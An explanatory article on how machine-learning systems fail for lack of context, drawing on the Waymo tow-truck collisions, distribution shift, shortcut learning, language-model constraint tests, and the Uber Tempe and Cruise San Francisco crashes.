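# Contextual failures of machine-learning systems, and designs that make their decisions explainable and verifiable

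## What does it mean for a machine-learning system to fail for lack of context?

Machine-learning systems are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They drive taxis, suggest diagnoses, scan school entrances for weapons and carry out tasks on computers. Some of their failures come from attackers or broken sensors. In a contextual failure, every part works and nobody interferes, but the system does the wrong thing because it doesn't account for some fact about its situation that a competent person would have allowed for.

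Two collisions in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023 are a good example. A tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle when a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car also struck the pickup from behind. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was slight.

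Waymo described the vehicles' positions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the form on which a maker reports a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The tow truck was improperly driving straight along the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to its right. The pickup's rearmost wheels were at a sharp steering angle, so it neither lined up with the tow truck nor followed in its tracks. In a blog post, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo said its software had predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Most likely, the software detected the pickup but predicted its path from the direction it faced, as though it were moving under its own power. Waymo has not said this so directly, and the cause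 field on the NHTSA form reads only "NR", for "not reported".

A human driver would hardly have to think to know that a pickup on a hook goes where the tow truck pulls it, whichever way it faces. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, uses a phrase from philosophy, the "background of obviousness", for things that people know but never state, so that nobody turns them into rules for a machine. The column's conclusion that machines cannot read context at all is too strong, because engineers could supply this piece of context once they knew it was missing. Waymo began sending out a fix nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024. It is much harder to say how many other pieces are missing.

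A contextual failure is a harmful or wrong decision that a system makes because it lacked, ignored or misread relevant facts about its situation, with no attack and no broken part. *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* defines a closely related term, "contextual errors", as outputs that look plausible but miss critical information about the patient or the situation. The Phoenix prediction was similarly plausible, since a truck nearly always goes where it points.

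The definition depends heavily on the word "relevant", which is imprecise. After a crash, any missing fact can look relevant. A fairer test is whether a competent person in the same position would have used the fact at the time, though even that leaves room for dispute. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the early decades of AI that experts who can state their rules still cannot state how they recognise when a rule applies. Anyone who has to decide after an accident what the machine ought to have noticed faces the same difficulty.

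### Attacks, faults, misuse and plain mistakes

In an adversarial attack, a person deliberately alters an input to make a model err, for example by sticking tape on a stop sign so that a car's software reads it as a speed limit. Researchers have known since 2014 that alterations too small for the human eye to see can be enough, as *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) recounts. When engineers fix one weak spot, attackers look for another, so the past frequency of an attack is a poor guide to its future frequency. Nobody arranged the badly hooked pickup in Phoenix to fool the software, so it makes sense to ask how often such a thing turns up on the road.

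Contextual failures are hard to distinguish from attacks when a natural cause has the same effect as deliberate tampering. Road-sign recognisers have mistaken stop signs stained by birds for speed-limit signs, according to Communications of the ACM. The model's weakness may be the same one that attackers exploit by putting tape on signs, and the case is a contextual failure only because the stain came from birds rather than an attacker.

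The car industry's standards treat broken parts separately from other causes of hazards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) assigns faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems to ISO 26262, attacks on its security to ISO/SAE 21434, and hazards from a system that works as designed to ISO 21448. ISO acknowledges in ISO 21448 that the shortcomings behind this last group of hazards could also be considered design faults. It keeps them separate because ISO 26262 is written on the assumption that the intended function is safe, and covers departures from it. In Phoenix, nobody reported such a departure, and the trouble lay in what the software did when it was running normally.

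Misuse is harder to exclude. In one of ISO's examples, a driver switches on a motorway feature in a city, and the car fails to react to a stop sign. The driver misused the feature, but the car also lacked the information that it was in a city. ISO calls this misuse whether or not the car has a locating component that prevents such activation, so the label does not establish who could more easily have prevented the harm. It is worth giving both descriptions when both apply.

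Models also make ordinary errors on familiar inputs. A model that reads 999 in 1,000 stop signs correctly will eventually misread a clean one in good light, and the error may have nothing to do with the situation. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the reliability of a machine-learning component, suggests a way to quantify the difference between such errors and failures for lack of context. An engineer lists the conditions that matter, such as rain (yes or no), wind (low or high) and time (day or night). Each combination is a situation, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. The method assumes that the probability of failure, *p*(*s*), is roughly constant within each situation *s*, so failures there behave like tosses of one biased coin.

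Suppose a component fails on 0.01 per cent of decisions in most conditions but on 5 per cent on wet nights, which account for one decision in a hundred. Its overall failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 5, or about 0.06 per cent, which describes neither condition. The failures at the 0.01 per cent rate are ordinary errors, but the jump to 5 per cent needs an explanation in terms of context. To find such a jump, somebody must first list the condition as one to check, and a pickup truck being towed backwards with its wheels turned is much harder to guess than rain.

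Some failures are not clearly due to a lack of context. A traffic camera in eastern China reported a driver for holding a phone when he was only scratching his face. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, attribute the error to the system missing information in the picture, since the driver's hand was empty. The error could equally be described as misreading the picture.

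### What sort of context goes missing

Chanda and Banerjee trace AI failures to 28 factors, which they sort by stage (input, processing, output) and by whether the makers did something wrong or left something undone. They warn that the categories are not airtight. A coarser sorting, by what was missing, is enough to follow most cases:

- A fact that nobody measured or supplied. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a clinician in Kenya reports that an AI assistant sometimes recommended medicines that are not available in the country.
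- A situation absent, or nearly absent, from the training data. Amazon's tool for screening job applicants marked women down, probably, as Chanda and Banerjee suggest, because it had learned from the CVs of a mostly male workforce.
- A possibility that the designers left out. A driverless shuttle in Las Vegas stopped for a reversing delivery truck but did not sound its horn, because nobody had provided for that, and the truck scraped it.
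- A recent event that the system has lost. A chat assistant would fail in this way if a user mentioned a nut allergy and it proposed a peanut sauce a hundred messages later.
- Social or legal meaning. Waymo's cars could drive on past a school bus with its lights still flashing because the software had concluded that they were in the bus's way, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

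The Phoenix collisions could fit more than one of these categories. Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, which suggests that the training data had too few examples of it. But the software may also have had no way to represent one vehicle towing another, which would be an omission by the designers. More examples would help with the first problem but may do little for the second. Nothing Waymo has published establishes which problem caused the collisions.

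Other taxonomies group failures differently to serve other purposes. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) classifies fifteen ways in which applications built on language models go wrong. It lists "context loss" among the failures that arise before the model generates anything and that do not depend on the model's quality. The same group includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. This grouping may suit an engineer who has to fix how input reaches the model, but anyone who wants to know whether an attacker was involved has to separate the two.

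### How a driving system works, and where

In training, an algorithm adjusts a machine-learning model until its outputs fit a body of example data. The model is then deployed, meaning that it handles new inputs in real use. A model that fits its training data can still fail in deployment because of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use, or because it has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it. Neither term is a synonym for contextual failure. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) notes practitioners' reports that some shifts do no harm and that some failures never show up as a shift.

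The engineering standards body SAE International defines an automated driving system (ADS) in *J3016* (2021) as the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. *J3016* sets out the levels of driving automation and reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over, at Level 4 the system needs no such person but works only within limits, and at Level 5 it works without those limits. An ADS usually works in stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning chooses a path for the car that avoids those predicted positions. An error at one stage passes to the next, so a planner that works correctly can still steer the car into a pickup if the prediction stage got the pickup's position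 wrong.

The limits of a system are its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. Makers can change these limits. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The car had the relevant information but gave it too little weight. While Waymo worked on a final fix, it withdrew its cars from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Regulators can also change the limits. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the state can restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's fleet drives.

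When a driverless car cannot interpret a scene, one of its two main recourses is remote assistance, in which a distant human gives it information or advice without steering it. SAE added the term to J3016 in 2021, along with "remote driving", in which the human does steer. Remote assistance gives the car context from someone who has it, and Waymo has extended it for that reason. After Waymo's cars drove into closed motorway construction zones in 2026, the remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) included more capability for remote helpers to deal with a car in such a zone.

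The other recourse is to stop. The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), compares two cars that halt in a live traffic lane. In the first, the driveshaft has snapped, and no driver could have reached the shoulder. In the second, a collision with a deer has knocked out sensors, so the system cannot detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best that this damaged system can do, but a working one would have done better. Smith would call the damaged system's best the "attainable" standard and the working system's the "expected" standard. He objects that J3016 defines the minimal risk condition by the attainable standard but often uses the term in the expected sense,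 as when it separates Level 3 from Level 4. Under the attainable definition, every system that manages to stop has achieved the minimal risk condition. Smith's objection is sound, and it applies to missing context as well as to missing sensors. Whether stopping is safe depends on what surrounds the car, and a system that has misread its surroundings may stop in the wrong place.

In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in a system's specification or performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour even though no component is broken. It may be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included, or a performance limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either can cause no problems for years until a triggering condition activates it. In Phoenix, the triggering condition was the angled tow, and the insufficiency was in the prediction of the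 pickup's path. The concept overlaps heavily with contextual failure, but it also includes confusing controls and a plain lack of accuracy, and the standard applies only to road vehicles.

### Explaining a decision and checking a system

Writers on AI use explainability, interpretability and transparency loosely, sometimes as synonyms. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's decision in a form that its audience understands. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow the model's workings directly, as with a short list of if-then rules. Transparency is openness about the system's code, data and records. A company could publish every line of its software without helping passengers understand its decisions. Umbrello and Yampolskiy (2021) make this point about transparency in general in *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*.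 Waymo's "orientation mismatch" is an explanation that most readers can follow, but outsiders cannot check from a blog post whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the decision.

Verification and validation are also easy to confuse. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Validation checks that the specification is the right one for the real use. If a specification requires a car to stay at least a metre away from the predicted path of every other vehicle, engineers might correctly prove that the planner never breaks this rule. The car could still hit the pickup in Phoenix, because the rule concerns predicted paths and the prediction was wrong. The planner would have passed verification, but the specification would have failed validation. Neither check can cover every situation,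 so engineers may add a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system in use and raises an alarm or limits the system when conditions look wrong.

This leaves open who decides what a specification should contain and which decisions need explaining. Value-sensitive design is a method for answering such questions. Designers identify the stakeholders, who include both the people who use a technology and others it affects, and turn what these people value into technical requirements. They investigate which values are at stake (conceptual), what people want and do (empirical), and what the technology allows (technical), and repeat these investigations until the results fit together.

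## Why can a system that passes its tests go wrong in a new situation?

Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training, so the model has not seen the answers. They pick these examples at random from the same pool as the training data, which means the test covers the same places, seasons and habits in nearly the same proportions. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). A good score on it is strong evidence that the model will work on similar data, but weak evidence that it will work in other conditions.

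### Averaging over what the model cannot see

Suppose that a model predicts an answer *y* from an input *x*, and that the answer also depends on a context *c* that the input leaves out. Then

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) × *p*(*c* | *x*), summed over every context *c*.

The probability of an answer given only the input is the average of its probabilities in each context, weighted by how often that context occurs with this input. A model that never observes the context *c* can at best learn this average, with the weights that held in the training data.

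Take an invented route planner that predicts from a map whether a road will be passable. The map does not show whether the river has flooded. To keep the sums simple, floods are equally likely on every road, so *c* is independent of *x*. On dry days the answer "yes" is right with probability 0.95, and on flood days with probability 0.10. Flood days made up 2 per cent of the training data, so the model learns

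0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.933.

Now the planner goes into service in a wet season, when 40 per cent of its uses fall on flood days. The probability that "yes" is right becomes

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61.

Only the mix of dry days and flood days has changed. The model's code is the same, and so is the right answer for any given road on a dry day or a flood day. The model's confidence is still 93.3 per cent.

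An i.i.d. test would have given almost no warning. If the designers had connected the planner to a flood gauge, so that it could answer "yes" on dry days and "no" on flood days, its accuracy on the test data would have risen from 93.3 to 94.9 per cent. That gain might not seem worth the price of the gauge, but in the wet season the same gauge would raise accuracy from 61 to 93 per cent. The benefit that a test shows for a piece of context depends on how often that context mattered in the data the developers happened to collect.

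Retraining on wet-season data would lower the model's confidence to 61 per cent. That figure would better reflect the model's uncertainty, and a cautious driver could use it, but the planner still could not distinguish a flooded road from a dry one.

### Which shifts more data can cure

Researchers classify distribution shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but the relation between inputs and right answers, *p*(*y* | *x*), does not. For example, a camera system might be trained mostly on daylight scenes and used mostly at night. More data from the original source can fix this if the source contains some night scenes, because the relation the system learns from them will still hold in use. If the source contains no night scenes, more daylight pictures will not help.

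In label shift, the frequencies of the answers, *p*(*y*), change, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, *p*(*x* | *y*), stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, more of the people who cough have the disease, although the disease causes the same cough as before. Collecting more of the old data would not help, because it would reflect the old frequencies. Anyone who knows the new frequencies can easily correct the model's predictions by multiplying its probability for each answer by the ratio of that answer's new frequency to its old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

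Concept shift is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*) itself. The same input now calls for a different answer, so training on more of the old data reinforces a relation that no longer holds. Google's flu predictor probably failed this way. In 2008 the company's researchers noticed that searches about flu tracked the illness in a region, and their model was accurate at first. By 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was, and Google dropped it in 2015. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Google released few details, but the model seems to have performed poorly when people's search habits changed, and Google's own product changes caused some of those shifts.

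The route planner's problem is also concept shift, because the correct answer for the same map changes. If the gauge reading were one of its inputs, the same floods would count as covariate shift, because flood days would become more frequent but the correct answer for each combination of map and reading would stay the same. So whether more data can fix a shift depends partly on the system's inputs, and if a relevant input is missing, no amount of old data may be enough.

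These categories help identify what kind of remedy to look for, but they are a poor guide to how much damage to expect. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested models that classify, search and generate program code, and found that none did best throughout. A shift in the code's tokens, the words and symbols that make it up, cut search scores by 30 to 41 per cent on one set of Python programs. A shift in syntactic structure lowered classification accuracy by 13 to 16 per cent on one data set and raised it by 1 to 2 per cent on another.

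### Shortcuts

Often several rules fit the training data equally well, and training settles on one that fails in other situations. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy task, in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use the objects' position and ignore their shape. It therefore did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the same as random guessing.

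A person would sort the pictures by shape, but nothing in the training set favoured shape over position. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. A network using any of these rules would pass an i.i.d. test, so the test can't show which one it learned. Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions that come with its architecture, data, objective and training procedure. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, could not have used position in this way. The most common training objective for classifiers also does little to make a network learn more once it has found one simple cue that works.

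A larger data set does not reliably remove a shortcut. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a larger collection will have the same pattern, and a model that relies on the grass will still miss a cow on a beach. Some hospital models learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease for the same reason.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used collection of real and fake news articles. A pretrained transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, separated the two almost perfectly on held-out articles in all five training runs, but failed almost completely on articles about different topics. Part of such a drop can come from label shift, because the new topics contain a different share of fake articles, so the audit also used measures that are insensitive to that share. The transformer still scored well below a simple linear model on those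 measures. It had little trouble with articles from a different period, so a developer who had tested only for changes over time would have missed the problem.

Large models that take both text and images can also rely on shortcuts. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six benchmarks of visual understanding with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with the images. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10 per cent.

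This result casts more doubt on the benchmarks than on the models. The ratio of 70 to 80 per cent includes answers that a model would get right by luck, and a model that can manage without a picture may still use one when it has it. But the result does show that a high score doesn't prove a model used the pictures. In a further experiment that tested the models more directly, Asadi and colleagues asked about images that nobody had attached, and the models confidently described them more than 60 per cent of the time. If someone's photograph of a mole failed to upload, a model could still give them a diagnosis.

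### Equal scores, different models

In the stars-and-moons task, the network's design favoured one rule over the others, but sometimes the rule a network learns depends on chance. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines such things as a network's starting values. On ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, their average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

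The fall in the average is an ordinary effect of a shift in the inputs. The wider spread, about twenty times as large, comes from underspecification. Two of these networks could score the same on the test but differ by several points on the pixelated pictures, so nobody could have used the test score to choose between them.

When a shortcut raises the test score, developers have to change the data or the training objective, and may have to accept a lower score. With underspecification, good and bad rules score equally well, so developers can use a second test on deliberately altered data to pick out the better model without lowering the score on the first.

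Chance seems to affect larger language models less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much language models' predictions differed when only the random seed changed. The predictions converged early in training, then diverged sharply. Those of larger models slowly converged again, while those of smaller models never did. Consistent models can still be wrong, however, because they can all rely on the same shortcut.

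### Why rules written by hand do not remove the difficulty

Training can pick up the wrong rule, but writing the right one by hand is also hard. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, spent years trying to express common sense as sentences of logic, and found that even very simple rules cause trouble. His *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) gives a rule about boats: if things get into a boat on one shore, someone propels it to the other shore, and the things get out, then they are on the other shore. McCarthy called this rule "too rigid to be true", because the boat may leak or have no oars. An engineer can add those exceptions, but a critic will think of another. McCarthy named this the qualification problem, meaning that nobody can list in advance everything that might prevent an action from working.

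McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates this with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-seat rowboat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A solver proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. Once the questioner excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter. When told the intended solution, the solver objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. McCarthy's solver is an inventive dunce whose objections are all logically sound.

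McCarthy's proposed solution, which he called circumscription, was to let a program jump to conclusions. The program would have a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and would conjecture that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. In ordinary logic, a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. With circumscription, adding "the boat has a leak" removes the conclusion that the boat can cross, which is how people reason too.

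As McCarthy acknowledged, the conjecture is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. Suppose a program facing the tow truck in Phoenix had a rule that a vehicle goes where it points unless something prevents it. With no recorded fact about the hook, the program would make the same wrong prediction as Waymo's software. Circumscription spares the engineer from listing every exception, but a person or a system still has to detect the hook.

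McCarthy also doubted that probabilities would help. People picture the normal crossing before they think of bridges or monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. When used as a design tool, the formula for averaging over contexts has the same weakness, because someone must first list the contexts.

### Do large language models know the exceptions?

Language models can miss unstated exceptions, even though they have learned from an enormous amount of text that contains most of what McCarthy wanted to write down. In a question that spread online in February 2026, someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and must choose whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026) found that 42 of the 53 recommended walking.

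*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that people discussing the question online connected it with the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. McCarthy used the term for the problem of expressing what an event leaves unchanged. The forgotten car is closer to the qualification problem, because walking to the car wash gets the car washed only if the car is already there.

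In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 tasks that cannot work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with numbers that invite calculation. Of 12 models, the best pointed out the flaw and declined to go along with it in 54.8 per cent of cases, and eight did so in less than 30 per cent. The researchers kept the tasks that a strong model had already failed, so these results don't show how often models fail in everyday use. When asked plainly about the missing fact, models could often state it, so they had the knowledge but did not apply it to the task.

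But a model can also pass such a test for a bad reason. One that always recommends driving will get the car wash right without taking any account of the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 scenarios in two versions that differ by a few words at most. In one version an unstated constraint applies, as when somebody has a couch to move, and in the other it does not, because the couch has become a lamp. They scored each model by its selectivity,

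*S* = *p*(A) − *p*(R),

where *p*(A) is how often the model chooses the action that respects the constraint when the constraint is active, and *p*(R) is how often it chooses the same action after the edit has removed the constraint. A model that always plays safe scores zero.

Claude Opus 4.6 took the constraint into account every time it applied, but also in 18 per cent of cases where it did not, giving a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, and only one of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored slightly higher. The human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep. The models did worst when an object had to be present, as a car does at a car wash. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive only 46 per cent of the time on average.

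Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. If a model's answer rested on the need to bring the car, distance would make no difference. In all seven, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car made the models favour driving more at every distance, but their preference still depended on distance. One model gave the right answer at every distance only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Distance is a cue that usually works, like grass for recognising cows.

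The two groups disagree about how easily prompting can fix this. Wu and colleagues report that adding simple instructions closes much of the gap. Li and colleagues found that only one of twelve combinations of prompt and model improved selectivity, and only slightly. The studies used different prompts and tasks, so neither result refutes the other. But every task in the first study contains a flaw, so an instruction that merely makes a model more suspicious would raise its score. The paired design is therefore the better test of whether a model can tell when a constraint matters. Both studies predate the newest models, which may well do better.

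### The long tail

These failures matter because unusual situations are common in total, even though each kind is rare. Engineers call this the long tail. If there were 10,000 kinds of odd event on the road, and each occurred independently in one trip in a million, the probability that a trip included at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 per cent. A fleet that made 100,000 trips a day would have about a thousand odd trips daily, although any particular kind of event would occur only about once in ten days.

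If 1 per cent of trips are odd, split equally among 10,000 kinds, each kind occurs about once in a million trips. A system that handled every ordinary trip and failed on every odd one would still score 99 per cent in an i.i.d. test. Collecting more data helps, but ever more slowly. After a million trips, about 3,700 of the 10,000 kinds would not have appeared. A second million would reduce that to about 1,350, uncovering fewer than half as many new kinds as the first. Real driving is harder to cover, because some events are far rarer than one trip in a million and new ones keep arising.

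A single example is usually not enough to learn from. Fehlauer and colleagues compared language models trained with different random seeds and found that they agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones. Similarly, a self-driving car that has encountered one badly hooked pickup may have learned about towing in general or only about that pickup.

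## How did missing context lead to the Uber and Cruise crashes?

Driving software can misread common events as well as rare ones. On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. This kind of crossing is so common that Uber trained its test operators to expect it. A much more unusual crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Both cars kept detailed records, so investigators could work out what each system detected at each moment and what it failed to infer.

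### Tempe: a pedestrian without a past

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.

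Uber's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its history. The goal depended on the label the software had given the object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could still predict a crossing from the pedestrian's speed and direction as long as the label stayed "pedestrian". The history was the list of the object's previously tracked locations. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using that list and started a new one.

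| Seconds before impact | What the software detected | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A "vehicle", found by radar | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, treated as new | Standing still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, with no history | Standing still |
| 3.9 | The same vehicle, with a short history | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately travelling along that lane and standing still |
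| 2.6 | A bicycle, with no history | Standing still |
| 2.5 | The same bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Standing still; the car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Too late to steer around it; the software held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | The same bicycle | An alert sounded and the car planned to slow gradually |

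The car hit her at 39 mph. Its sensors had first detected her when she was about 350 feet away, and her successive positions would have shown something moving sideways across the road. The software never detected this movement because each time it relabeled her, it disregarded her earlier positions. It also assigned her misleading goals based on the labels, since vehicles and bicycles usually travel along a lane, not across it.

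The NTSB attributes the wrong labels and predictions to a design that made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. That can't be the whole explanation, because the software never labelled this woman a pedestrian, so giving pedestrians the goal of crossing mid-road would not have helped her. Losing her tracking history probably mattered more. A person watching from the kerb might also have been unsure at first, in the dark, whether she was cycling or on foot, but would have seen that she was crossing the road.

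### Why the car did not brake

The software did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber's design then kept it from braking hard. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or required deceleration to increase faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second to check that the hazard was real and give the operator a chance to act. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. But the operator got no alert when the delay began.

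After the second had passed, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within Uber's limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

NTSB's figures allow a rough calculation of what these limits cost. At 1.2 seconds the car was doing 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. To stop in that distance it needed a deceleration of

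*v*² / 2*d* = 19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s², or about 0.86 g.

This was more than Uber allowed but less than the 0.92 g that the police calculated for this car on this road. Full braking might therefore have just stopped the car in time if the brakes had responded without delay. If the car had braked at once but within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because the braking force would have built up too slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

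The car had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario with a real car and a moving dummy, the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

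### The operator and the company

NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and did not look up until one second before. NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

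The evidence supports this account for the middle of the sequence. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and by the NTSB's cautious estimate, full braking as late as two seconds before impact would have stopped it in time. But the operator's distraction explains neither the software's wrong predictions nor the last 1.2 seconds, when the software had recognised the danger but braking was held back under Uber's rules. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

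NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing them. Other contributing factors included Arizona's lax oversight of testing and the decision of the pedestrian, who had taken methamphetamine, to cross where she did.

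It is debatable whether the operator should come first in this list. She broke a rule she knew, but Uber made her its main safeguard in an emergency. NTSB itself reports that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, especially when failures are rare, and she had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Bruce Landsberg, NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. Either an attentive operator or Volvo's automatic braking would probably have prevented it, so neither safeguard's absence can be the only cause.

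### San Francisco: a collision in the next lane

The Cruise car had no operator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs its movements from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise filed both with California's utilities regulator, with parts of Exponent's analysis blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

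Before the crash, the Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. Both set off when it turned green, and a woman then started to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What the car had detected | What it did or failed to infer |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | A pedestrian, correctly labelled | Began tracking her |
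| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crossing its own lane | Predicted that she would get clear; sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Her path and the Nissan's, which could meet | Did not consider that the two might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hitting her, in view of a camera | Held its speed of 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | Only intermittent signs of her | Did not infer that she must still be close by |
| −0.78 | The woman landing in its lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Missed the last chance to avoid her by braking |
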